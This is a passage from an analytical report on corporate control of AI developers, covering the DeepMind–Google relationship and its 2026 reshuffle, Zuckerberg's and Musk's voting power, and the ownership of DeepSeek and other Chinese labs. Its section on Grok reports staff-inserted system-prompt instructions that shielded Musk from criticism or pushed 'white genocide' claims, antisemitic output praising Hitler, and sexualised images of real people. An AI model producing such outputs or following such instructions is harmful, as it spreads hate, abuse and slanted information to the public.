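The founders may have obtained more than a verbal promise. In 2019, The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. According to the magazine's source, it put any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built under the ethics board's control. The agreement's text is not public, so it is unclear who could enforce it or how Google could amend it.

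DeepMind's leaders also wanted a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed the kind nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control such powerful technology. Google refused after years of talks, and DeepMind's leaders told staff in April 2021 that the negotiations were over. The Journal also reported that a board mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

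DeepMind was in a weak position to insist. It lost £477 million in 2019, according to its accounts, and a Google company wrote off £1.1 billion of debt DeepMind owed that year. Most of its revenue came from other parts of Alphabet. Even with its own trustees, DeepMind would have needed Google's money and chips, which might have given Google the kind of leverage Microsoft had over OpenAI.

The dispute over a separate structure for DeepMind is the clearest contested decision between the laboratory and its parent. The two sides disagreed for years, and Google's choice stood. The evidence comes largely from anonymous accounts in the press, but the outcome is not in doubt, since DeepMind never got the separate structure.

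### When a promise binds the buyer

A company's founders have the most bargaining power just before they sell. Afterwards the buyer owns the shares, elects the board and can rewrite the charter. The buyer can also abandon promises it made to the founders, unless someone outside its control has a legal right to enforce them.

Suppose a technology firm buys all of Tern's shares and promises that an outside ethics panel will be able to veto military contracts. The promise could take several forms:

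| Form of the promise | Who could enforce it | How the buyer could end it |
|---|---|---|
| A public statement | Usually nobody | Announce a new policy |
| A clause in Tern's charter | Tern's shareholders, meaning the buyer | Amend the charter |
| A contract between the buyer and Tern | Tern, whose directors the buyer chooses | Have Tern agree to cancel it |
| A contract with Holm, Tern's founder | Holm | Obtain Holm's consent, or break the contract and risk a lawsuit |
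| A special share that an outside trust holds | The trust | Obtain the trust's consent, if the charter requires it |

A parent controls both sides of a contract with its subsidiary, so the contract is weaker than it looks. Holm's contract is stronger because Holm can sue. But a court may award only money, and Holm would struggle to prove a financial loss from a missing ethics panel. A careful seller would therefore specify the panel's powers, who appoints its members, and a remedy, such as a court order that blocks the military contract.

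Ben & Jerry's obtained rights of this kind when it sold itself to Unilever in 2000. The merger agreement made an independent board responsible for the company's social mission. When Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business in 2022, that board sued. A judge declined to intervene early in the case, and the two sides later settled. The board's rights did not guarantee a win, but they did allow it to challenge Unilever in court. DeepMind's ethics board is not known to have done anything similar.

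### What the 2023 merger changed

Google had a second leading AI laboratory, Google Brain, within its research division. The two groups worked separately until April 2023, when Pichai combined them as Google DeepMind. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT five months earlier. Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became Google's chief scientist.

The merger gave Hassabis more people, more computing power and responsibility for Gemini, the family of models that Google puts into its products. It also ended what remained of DeepMind's separate status. Alphabet had reported DeepMind's results under "Other Bets", the experimental businesses it keeps apart from Google, but after the merger it counted the laboratory among its central costs. In 2024 Pichai moved more model-building teams and the Gemini app team into the laboratory.

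Hassabis therefore gained authority within Google as his laboratory lost independence. A research group that publishes papers can set its own direction for years without much effect on its parent company. Once Search and Google Cloud depend on the group's models, their managers have reason to care about its release dates, budget and share of the chips.

### The reshuffle of August 5, 2026

In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced that Hassabis would hand over daily management and become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took charge as senior vice president. He oversees Gemini, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that work with outside developers. Nolan notes that Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive.

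The company presented the change as one that Hassabis wanted. Pichai told staff that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a role in which Hassabis could focus on shaping the future of AGI, according to Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*. In a social media post quoted in AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted to concentrate on long-term strategy and scientific breakthroughs, including his work at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, which he still runs.

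Press reports gave further reasons:

- Hassabis had lost interest in the job. 凤凰网科技's *谷歌AI人事地震内幕* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Semafor, cites two people familiar with his thinking. They said that nobody forced him out and that he had been considering the move for at least a year.
- Google executives wanted more attention to revenue. 财联社's *谷歌AI急了！从创始人下场督战到DeepMind大洗牌，Gemini能否实现突围？* (2026), from a Chinese financial news service, reports that they were unhappy with how little Hassabis attended to the commercial side.
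- Gemini had fallen behind. Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but delayed it after internal tests found it weaker than its competitors in areas such as coding. This comes from Cai (2026), in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters report based on interviews with seven people.
- The laboratory and Google Cloud were competing for chips. One of Cai's sources said that senior cloud managers expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease the tension.

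Both accounts could be true, since Hassabis may have wanted to leave the job and his colleagues may have wanted someone else to do it. His allies at Google had earlier told Reuters that he did not neglect the business, so the complaint about revenue may reflect one faction's view.

### Who could move whom

Pichai had the formal right to change Hassabis's job, possibly without a board vote. The board appoints Alphabet's executive officers, but the April proxy statement named five of them, and Hassabis was not one. Hassabis apparently agreed to the move, so it does not show that Pichai could have removed him against his will.

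An earlier appointment is better evidence of Pichai's power, because it helped to change who made the decisions while Hassabis was still chief executive. In 2025 Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, with the task of putting Gemini into all the company's products. Kavukcuoglu kept his post at DeepMind under Hassabis but also reported directly to Pichai. Four of Cai's sources said some of the laboratory's leaders lost influence in the following months while Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in Gemini's development. Five said he had been overseeing model development for more than a year before August 2026.

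Kavukcuoglu had also built up his own position, moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. According to one source in *谷歌 AI 重组内幕曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters report, he rather than Hassabis was the laboratory's main contact with Google Cloud even before the move. The August announcement gave him formal authority over work he was already directing. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind* adds that he remains chief AI architect for the whole company, so he now both runs the laboratory and decides how Google's products use its models.

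Hassabis's new title is less powerful than it sounds, because a division has no board for him to lead. He has only the authority that Pichai gives him. Hassabis will advise on models and research, and Kavukcuoglu may listen to him because he founded the laboratory and won a Nobel Prize, but this would give Hassabis influence rather than control.

The relationship has not always favoured Google. In February 2024 it had to suspend Gemini's generation of pictures of people after the model produced historically absurd images. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, reports that Hassabis then demanded more control and got it. He could win concessions when Google needed him to repair a failure. By August 2026 Google was again in difficulty, but it had a deputy ready to take over.

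Most of the laboratory's employees learned of the reshuffle as it became public. The next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told them that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Some staff worried about the laboratory's autonomy, but they did not revolt as OpenAI's staff had in 2023. A revolt would have been harder to win at DeepMind, because OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave their company almost empty, whereas Google would still have had its search and advertising revenue. Hassabis had also endorsed the change, so staff had no dismissed leader to bring back.

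Senior researchers can still leave one at a time, and several did. Gemini's co-lead Noam Shazeer had gone to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had joined Anthropic, in which Google owns a stake. On the day of the reshuffle, Dean announced he was leaving to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, with three other senior Google researchers. He told the New York Times that outside a public company the team could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's leaders had wanted similar freedom without leaving. But Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power.

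### Who approves a Gemini release

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is its policy for models with dangerous abilities. The February 2025 version lists levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. Once a model reaches one of these levels, Google must prepare a safety case, a documented argument that its safeguards are adequate. An internal governance body must accept that argument before the model's general release.

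The framework names three such bodies: the laboratory's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's company-wide Trust and Compliance Council. According to the proxy statement, Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, co-chairs the Trust and Compliance Council. He also oversees Alphabet's teams for responsible AI development.

On paper, a council can hold back a dangerous model by rejecting its safety case. Its members work at the company, so they should be able to get test results more easily than the part-time directors on OpenAI's safety committee. But they are also part of the hierarchy they have to check, and Kavukcuoglu or Pichai can influence their careers. The company can also rewrite the framework without asking an outside body. The chair of OpenAI's committee does not sit on the company's board, and OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general limit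 what management can change. Google's councils are not known to have comparable protection.

It is less clear who approves a model that has not reached a dangerous level. Kavukcuoglu probably does, since Cailian Press (财联社) reports that he has the final say on major matters at the laboratory. Pichai can overrule him, and the board could reserve the decision for itself.

The delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro does not show whether the councils can stop a launch. Google reportedly held the model back because it performed poorly, which gave its commercial managers as much reason to wait as its safety staff. The councils' power to stop a launch should be considered untested, since no council is publicly known to have stopped a model that Kavukcuoglu or Pichai wanted to release.

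### Brin without a title

Brin gave up his executive post in 2019 but returned to work on AI after ChatGPT appeared. He remains a director of Alphabet but has no management job there. In February 2025 the New York Times reported on a memo in which he urged Gemini staff to come to the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity.

Brin remained involved in 2026. At a meeting with hundreds of employees in April, as Anthropic previewed its Mythos model, he urged the laboratory to move faster, according to one of Cai's sources. Two people said he had pressed important AI staff to go "all in" on Gemini. One said he had used his implicit power as a co-founder to push resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. One person in the same report said Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. Google declined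 to comment on Brin's role.

Brin has no formal right to assign chips or choose a training method. As a single director, he cannot give orders to staff, and his 25.3% of the votes matters only when shareholders vote. But Pichai and any engineer who hears a request from Brin know that Brin and Page can replace the board that employs Pichai. Brin also spends time with the people who train the models, so he is better informed than most directors.

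Brin is therefore well placed to turn his influence into control, but there is little evidence that he has. Several of the claims rest on one anonymous person, and the Chinese accounts that repeat them draw on the same Reuters interviews. The reporting establishes that Brin pushed for certain spending, but not how much of it Google would have approved anyway. Pichai also wanted a faster Gemini and had promoted Kavukcuoglu himself. A better test would be a case in which Brin and Pichai wanted the same chips for different projects.

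## Meta and xAI: one person with a majority of the votes

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60.6% of the votes at Meta. SpaceX, the rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. After SpaceX listed in June, Elon Musk had 82.3% of its votes. Each man is also chief executive and chair of the board at his company. Unlike Page and Brin at Alphabet, neither needs a second person's agreement to elect the directors. It is therefore easy to tell who formally controls each company, but harder to find out which decisions about AI each man makes himself.

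### Two ways to hold a board

At both companies, the founder's Class B shares carry ten votes each and the public's Class A shares carry one. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg owns only 13.4% of Meta. His share of the vote was 53.7% in 2013. It has grown since then because Meta bought back large numbers of Class A shares, even though it pays its staff partly in new stock. When he sells a Class B share, it becomes a Class A share, so each sale reduces his votes.

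In May, before SpaceX's listing, investingLive (2026) reported from the company's filing that Musk held 85.1% of the votes. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* estimated that the sale of new shares would reduce this to 82.4%, or to 82.3% if the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them. SpaceX announced after the offering closed that they had bought them all.

Unlike Meta, SpaceX also gives its Class B shareholders the sole right to elect a majority of the directors, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). All shareholders together elect the rest. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, puts the majority at 51% and objects that the right lasts as long as one Class B share exists. Echo Wang of Reuters reported that SpaceX planned a board of nine, so 51% means five seats.

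At Tern, Holm lost the majority when the company sold 1,200 new shares. Under SpaceX's rule, Holm would still elect three of the five directors. Even if Holm sold 199 of the original 200 ten-vote shares and they became ordinary shares, Holm could still fill those three seats with the last one, which would carry less than 0.5% of Tern's votes. Other people own some of SpaceX's Class B stock, so Musk has to keep a majority of it. He held 93.6% in May. If Class B shares lose their extra votes when he sells them, as Zuckerberg's do, Musk could sell about 93% of his before the other holders had as many as he did.

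| | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's share of the votes | 60.6% (October 2026) | 82.3% (after the June 2026 listing) |
| Who elects the board | All shareholders together | Class B elects 51%, and all shareholders together elect the rest |
| When the founder can no longer choose most of the board | When he no longer has a majority of all votes | When he no longer has a majority of the Class B votes, whatever his share of all votes |

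SpaceX's board can in principle dismiss Musk as chief executive, but he can remove the five Class B directors and fill their seats. The other four directors would need at least one of those five to join them, and Musk could replace that person before the vote. If the directors dismissed him without warning, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, he could replace them afterwards and have the new board reappoint him, without needing his employees to threaten to resign.

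Zuckerberg could do the same at Meta with his ordinary majority, and he may not need to call a meeting. On October 20, 2026, companies that hold his shares approved a new charter by written consent. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), the notice to the other shareholders, states that these companies had 56.1% of the votes and that no further shareholder approval was necessary.

### The dispute over non-voting shares

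That charter came out of Zuckerberg's best-documented disagreement with his directors, over how to pay for AI. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in May 2026 management showed the board forecasts that Meta would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Zuckerberg told a committee of directors that he would not support a large sale of stock that reduced his voting power. He also faced a possible tax under Proposition 40, a ballot measure for a one-time 5% tax on California's billionaires.

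The committee's three members were Robert Kimmitt, a former ambassador; Charlie Songhurst, a former Microsoft executive; and Tony Xu, the chief executive of DoorDash. They met 33 times in eight months. In August, Zuckerberg asked Meta to give every shareholder 20 non-voting Class C shares for each share they owned, and to give him a pay package, according to the complaint of shareholders who later sued (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*).

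The ratio of new shares to old determines how much of his stake a founder can sell without losing votes. With 20 new shares for each old one, about 95% (20/21) of the value of Zuckerberg's holding would have been in non-voting stock, compared with half if there were one new share for each old one.

The committee called the request "excessive", and at one point its members discussed resigning. They settled on one Class C share for each existing share, with limits on Zuckerberg's sales. He could sell 20% of his new shares at once, a tenth of his economic stake, and the rest only along with an equal number of voting shares. He also promised to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years, according to *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026). Meta would issue more Class C shares later if its share price met very high targets.

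The directors therefore had real influence over the terms. But Zuckerberg still got the arrangement he had insisted on from the start, in which Meta could raise money without reducing his voting power. The committee could refuse him a particular deal, but its members could not expect to stay in office if they sold a large amount of voting stock over his objection.

Mark Zuckerberg's majority was not in immediate danger. Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before he lost it. The numbers in Meta's notice imply a total of about 5.63 billion votes. If Meta had raised $95 billion entirely by selling Class A stock at $625 a share, it would have added 152 million votes and reduced his share from 60.6% to about 59%. If he had instead sold a tenth of his stake as Class B stock, his share would have fallen to about 57.7%. In the short run, selling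 his own stock to pay a tax bill could reduce his share more than Meta's fundraising would. Over a longer period, the fundraising might reduce it more, since the forecasts ran to hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What the autumn equity raise does to his votes

On October 26, Meta announced a plan to raise up to $95 billion, with about $35 billion coming from Class A shares and convertible preferred stock and up to $60 billion from Class C shares. dpa-AFX's *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (2026) reported that Meta then increased the $35 billion portion to $37.5 billion, made up of $25 billion in Class A shares and $12.5 billion in preferred stock.

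The Class A sale consists of 40 million shares at $625 each, and the transactions must settle by November 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026). If nothing else changes, the sale will reduce Zuckerberg's share of the vote from 60.6% to about 60.2%. The preferred stock will later convert into Class A shares, which at the same price would add another 20 million votes and reduce his share to about 60%. The Class C shares would not reduce his share of the vote, however many Meta sold.

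Meta cannot sell them yet. On October 27, two pension funds for steamfitters and two individual investors sued Zuckerberg and the rest of the board in the Delaware Court of Chancery. They allege that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee by threatening to block any new voting shares and to leave California. They also argue that its members were not independent. Xu had disclosed a personal friendship with Zuckerberg but said it would not impair his judgment.

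The plaintiffs had a recent precedent. The same court had just stopped the internet company Cloudflare from adopting a plan to preserve its founders' votes, finding a reasonable chance that a committee there had acted to appease the founders, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. In Meta's case, the court first scheduled a hearing for January (Law360, *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*). Meta then agreed to issue no Class C shares before a ruling, and the trial is set for April 2027, according to *Meta无投票权股息计划突遭暂停 诉讼或拖累AI资本运作* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN.

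Zuckerberg had tried something similar in 2016, when the company, then called Facebook, planned to issue non-voting shares so that he could give away most of his stock and keep control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before he was due to testify. Shareholders with small stakes have therefore delayed one such plan and ended another, although they could never have outvoted him.

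### The superintelligence group

The dispute over shares was about how Meta raises money. The record of its AI group is better evidence of who directs the research.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that disappointed many developers. Two months later it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On June 30, Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that he was combining Meta's AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Wang would lead as chief AI officer. Zuckerberg recruited many of the group's researchers himself, offering them exceptionally high pay.

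Zuckerberg therefore chose the group's purpose, its leader and many of its senior researchers. As chief AI officer, Wang had authority within the group. In October 2025 he announced that it would cut about 600 jobs, mostly in the older research, product and infrastructure teams and none in TBD Lab, the small team of recent recruits that was building the next model. His ability to reorganise staff in this way shows that his role was more than advisory, although there is no public account of whether he needed Zuckerberg's consent.

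Wang also had to compete with other executives. In December 2025 the New York Times reported that Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, wanted his team to use Facebook and Instagram data to improve the company's feeds and advertising. Wang reportedly wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. When senior managers disagree about the purpose of a model, the chief executive has to settle the dispute or let one side prevail. The Times report does not establish which side Zuckerberg supported.

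The best-known person to leave was Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's research laboratory in 2013. After the reorganisation he reported to Wang. LeCun has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence on their own, but the new group was spending most of its money on them. He left at the end of 2025 to start his own company. He told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4 and sidelined the team responsible. LeCun had lost an internal argument, so his account may be one-sided, but the reorganisation and the job cuts are consistent with it.

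Some recruits also left, a few within weeks, and at least two went back to OpenAI. None of these departures is known to have changed the group's direction. Researchers with attractive offers elsewhere can make Zuckerberg pay more to keep them, but they would have to act together to make him reverse a decision.

Meta's board is not known to have altered the investment in Scale, Wang's appointment or the job cuts. It may have asked hard questions in private, or Zuckerberg may have adjusted his plans to suit the directors, so the board should be recorded as "untested" on these decisions. Its membership has also been changing. Director Dina Powell McCormick joined management, where she helps lead Meta's computing projects, and two other directors retired in May, according to Meta's proxy statement (2026).

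### Releasing model weights

Meta used to let anyone download its main models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. A developer who has the weights can run the model without Meta's permission, and Meta cannot take them back. In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg presented releasing the weights as good for both the world and Meta's business.

A year later he was more cautious, writing in *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The same month, the New York Times reported that Wang and other senior members of the new group had discussed developing a closed model instead of releasing Meta's most powerful open one. According to the report, such a change would need Zuckerberg's approval. Muse Spark, the first large model from Wang's group, came out in April 2026 without downloadable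 weights, although Meta said it hoped to release future versions openly.

LeCun and others at Meta had strongly defended open release, but those who favoured a closed model prevailed. It is less clear whether Zuckerberg had already changed his mind or Wang persuaded him. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Wang would have had real authority if Zuckerberg approved the change because he could not judge the alternatives himself. But Zuckerberg had publicly defended open weights for years, so he probably had his own opinion. He had formal control over the decision, and Wang had at least some influence.

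### xAI before SpaceX bought it

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, based on state records, that xAI had given up this status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission, and a year later one of his lawyers still described xAI as a benefit corporation in a court filing.

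The change probably had little immediate effect on Grok, xAI's chatbot. The directors' duty to consider the public benefit would have been hard to enforce even if it had remained. But the quiet change indicates that Musk faced few obstacles. At OpenAI, the foundation would have to approve a comparable change.

Musk then merged xAI with two of his other companies. In March 2025 xAI acquired X, his social network, and on February 2, 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI. SpaceX's prospectus treats both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control", because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. The second deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. If xAI was worth less than that, SpaceX's other shareholders paid too much. Their interests differed from those of xAI's investors, but there is no public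 sign that either group made Musk change the terms.

Since the merger, xAI has been part of a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. Like Google DeepMind, it has a parent that can redirect its money and chips. Musk runs that parent and can also replace most of its directors, which Pichai cannot do at Alphabet.

All eleven people who founded xAI with Musk had left by the end of March 2026, according to Business Insider. Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI in 2024, Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm, and several others left within weeks of the SpaceX merger. In March 2026, Musk wrote that xAI had not been "built right" the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations.

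xAI may have lost valuable knowledge when its founders left, but their departures did not weaken Musk's control. They left one or two at a time over about two years, so Musk could replace each of them, whereas OpenAI's employees prevailed in 2023 by threatening to leave together. The departures also removed most of the people who might have had enough standing to argue with Musk.

### Who changes Grok's instructions

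Grok answers questions on X, where millions of people can see its replies. Its behaviour depends on its training, on filters that block some requests, and on a system prompt, the written instructions it receives before each conversation. Adding a few words to the system prompt can change Grok's answers within minutes, so the right to edit the prompt is a form of control over the model.

| Date | What happened | Cause, according to xAI or its staff | What xAI did |
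|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee made the change without asking anyone | Removed the instruction after users found it |
| May 2025 | Grok raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | An employee bypassed the normal review of changes | Began publishing Grok's instructions and promised stricter review |
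| July 2025 | Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | Outdated code added instructions not to fear causing offence | Removed the code and apologised |
| January 2026 | Users had been generating sexualised images of real people, including children | Gaps in the safeguards | Limited the feature to paying users, then blocked such edits of real people |

If xAI's accounts are right, employees made the first two changes to what the model told the public without authority, bypassing the people who were supposed to approve them. In that case, a majority of the votes did not give Musk, or anyone else at the top, reliable control over the system prompt.

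xAI had an interest in blaming individuals, and it did not name the employee responsible in May. The instruction of February protected Musk from criticism, and the claims about South Africa resembled his own public statements. An employee may have tried to please him without any order to do so. That would still be a form of power, because staff who try to guess what their chief executive wants can carry out his wishes when he has said nothing.

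Musk also intervened openly. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok named low birth rates, a concern he has often raised. The New York Times reported the exchange in September 2025 and found that updates to Grok's instructions had moved many of its answers on political questions to the right. xAI's product soon matched Musk's stated preference, which is good evidence of de facto control.

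Responsibility for the image scandal is harder to assign. CNN, relying partly on anonymous sources, reported in January 2026 that Musk had long been unhappy with limits on Grok and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the preceding weeks. The article does not establish that he rejected a specific safeguard. The responsibility could lie with Musk, with staff who expected him to object to stricter filters, or with engineers who had too little time to test them.

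Musk's other jobs make this kind of delegation more likely. He is chief executive and chief technical officer of SpaceX and also runs Tesla, which leaves him little time to check what xAI's staff do. He can get his way on almost anything at xAI that he attends to, but employees may decide the rest by default.

### What could still stop them

Regulators have had the clearest success against Musk. Within about a week in January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, and California's attorney general opened another. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Public anger and pressure from advertisers may have contributed, so the change can't be credited to any single regulator. But X had first tried to keep the feature for paying customers, which suggests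 that outside pressure worked, though only after people had been harmed.

Lenders have leverage over both companies because AI requires more money than either can easily supply. Fortune (2026) reported that more than three-quarters of the proceeds of SpaceX's listing were earmarked before the sale, partly to repay debt to several investors. That left less than $18 billion for AI. In October, SpaceX disclosed a deal worth about $40 billion under which an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy AI chips and lease them to SpaceX. Meta still had $82.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, against $80.9 billion of long-term debt, but it had committed to about $825 billion of future spending. Until the Delaware trial, Meta cannot raise money from Class C shares and may have to borrow more. Lenders cannot dismiss either man, but they can refuse a loan or attach conditions,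 which makes some plans unaffordable.

Other shareholders can object, but with little effect. In 2026, a pension fund proposed that Meta move to one vote per share within about seven years, and the board opposed it, according to the data firm Boardroom Alpha. The proposal could not have passed without Zuckerberg's support.

Whether a court can help shareholders who would lose any vote depends on where the company is incorporated. In January 2024, a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's Tesla pay package, then worth about $56 billion, and within weeks he had moved SpaceX's incorporation from Delaware to Texas. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 29, lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they sue on its behalf. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking before it listed, 3% would be more than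 $52 billion. If SpaceX applies the 3% minimum, four small investors like those who sued Zuckerberg could not bring such a case against Musk.

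## Chinese developers: founders, parent companies and the party-state

Founders or senior managers formally control most of the leading Chinese developers, as they do at Meta and SpaceX. But the Chinese state has powers over these companies that do not depend on owning shares. It has used them to hold back chatbots, stop purchases of foreign chips and undo a sale to Meta. There is much less evidence that the state decides how the companies train their models or whether they publish them.

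### DeepSeek's investors without votes

Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades with the help of AI, and used its money and chips to start DeepSeek in 2023. The two companies are connected through Liang, and High-Flyer is not one of DeepSeek's five registered shareholders, though people often call it DeepSeek's parent.

DeepSeek first took outside money in 2026. It raised about 51 billion yuan in June and about 105.5 billion in the autumn, when investors valued it at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The shareholdings below come from company records of November 17, as reported in 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

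| Shareholder | Share | Who directs its votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.7% | Almost certainly Liang |
| Liang himself | 25.6% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership for investors in the second round | 17.3% | A company that Liang owns 99% of |
| Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership for investors in the first round | 7.0% | The same company |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.4% | The fund, which belongs to the state |

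In a Chinese limited company, owners normally vote in proportion to their capital contributions. A majority settles ordinary matters, and changing the company's articles takes two thirds. Liang's own stake and those of the two investor partnerships total 49.9%, just short of a majority, so his control depends on Ningbo Cheng'en. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates that he owns 67.42% of DeepSeek directly and indirectly. If he holds none of that through the investor partnerships, he must own about 84% of Ningbo Cheng'en. He would then direct 99.6% of the votes.

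The two investor partnerships separate investment from voting power. In each, one managing partner acts for the partnership, and the others contribute capital. Liang's company manages both partnerships, although it supplied only 0.0001% of the capital in the second, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, the largest investors in the second round, each contributed 9.6% of the second partnership's capital, equivalent to about 1.7% of DeepSeek.

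Chinese law requires a partnership agreement to state how the other partners can remove the managing partner. DeepSeek's agreements are not public, and they may give the investors an override right. But even if the investors took control of both partnerships from Liang, he would still have about 75% of the votes, counting Ningbo Cheng'en's, which is enough to change the articles of association alone.

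*DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports that state-backed investors supplied about 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round. Those shares amount to less than 5% of the company, and almost none of them carry a vote. Investors in both rounds gave up their votes, except for the national AI fund, which bought its first-round shares directly, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026).

The negotiations also suggest that Liang had more bargaining power than the investors. Some had expected a state chip fund to lead the first round, but Liang became the largest investor with about 20 billion yuan of his own, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Anonymous sources quoted in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) said that DeepSeek screened the investors in the second round and told those who wanted better terms that there was almost no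 room to negotiate. They also said that at least one state-owned investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to join such a structure. This indicates that state investors could decline to invest but could not use their money to gain a say in the company.

### Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance

The Qwen group is part of Alibaba, which is listed in New York and Hong Kong. Each share has one vote, but the Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers that had 17 members in mid-2025, may nominate a simple majority of the directors. If shareholders reject a nominee, the partnership can appoint someone else to the seat until the next annual meeting. Removing the partnership's nomination right requires 95% of the votes cast at a shareholder meeting, so holders of just over 5% of those votes can block the change. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, is still a partner but holds no executive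 post.

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, the start-up that makes the Kimi models, in 2023. Alibaba disclosed in its 2024 annual report that it had paid about $800 million for preferred shares amounting to roughly 36% of Moonshot. Tencent also invested. Later funding rounds have presumably reduced Alibaba's share. Investors with preferred shares often have a veto over a sale or a new share issue, but Moonshot has not published its shareholder agreement, so it is unconfirmed how much Yang can decide alone. Moonshot has competed with Alibaba despite the stake, releasing the weights of Kimi K2, a direct rival to Alibaba's Qwen, in July 2025.

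ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin and the chatbot Doubao, is private. It has said that outside investors own about 60% of the company, its founders 20% and its employees 20%. Its main founder, Zhang Yiming, resigned as chief executive in 2021, and Liang Rubo replaced him. Reuters reported that year that Zhang still had more than half the votes through special voting rights. If that is still true, he can replace the management without holding any office.

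Zhipu and MiniMax had to disclose more when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, holds shares that carry ten votes each. Hong Kong limits this advantage by requiring one vote per share on certain matters, such as changes to the articles of association and the choice of independent directors. Zhipu's shares all carry one vote. Its prospectus lists a group around the founders as the controlling shareholders, a label Hong Kong applies from 30% of the votes. The group's members act together and had roughly a third of the votes, so the other shareholders could outvote them if they united. Several of those other shareholders are funds backed by local governments.

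### Special management shares

A special management share is a small state holding, typically 1% of a subsidiary, that carries far more rights than a stake that size normally would. China's 2017 rules on internet news call for such shares in certain online news services but do not mention AI models.

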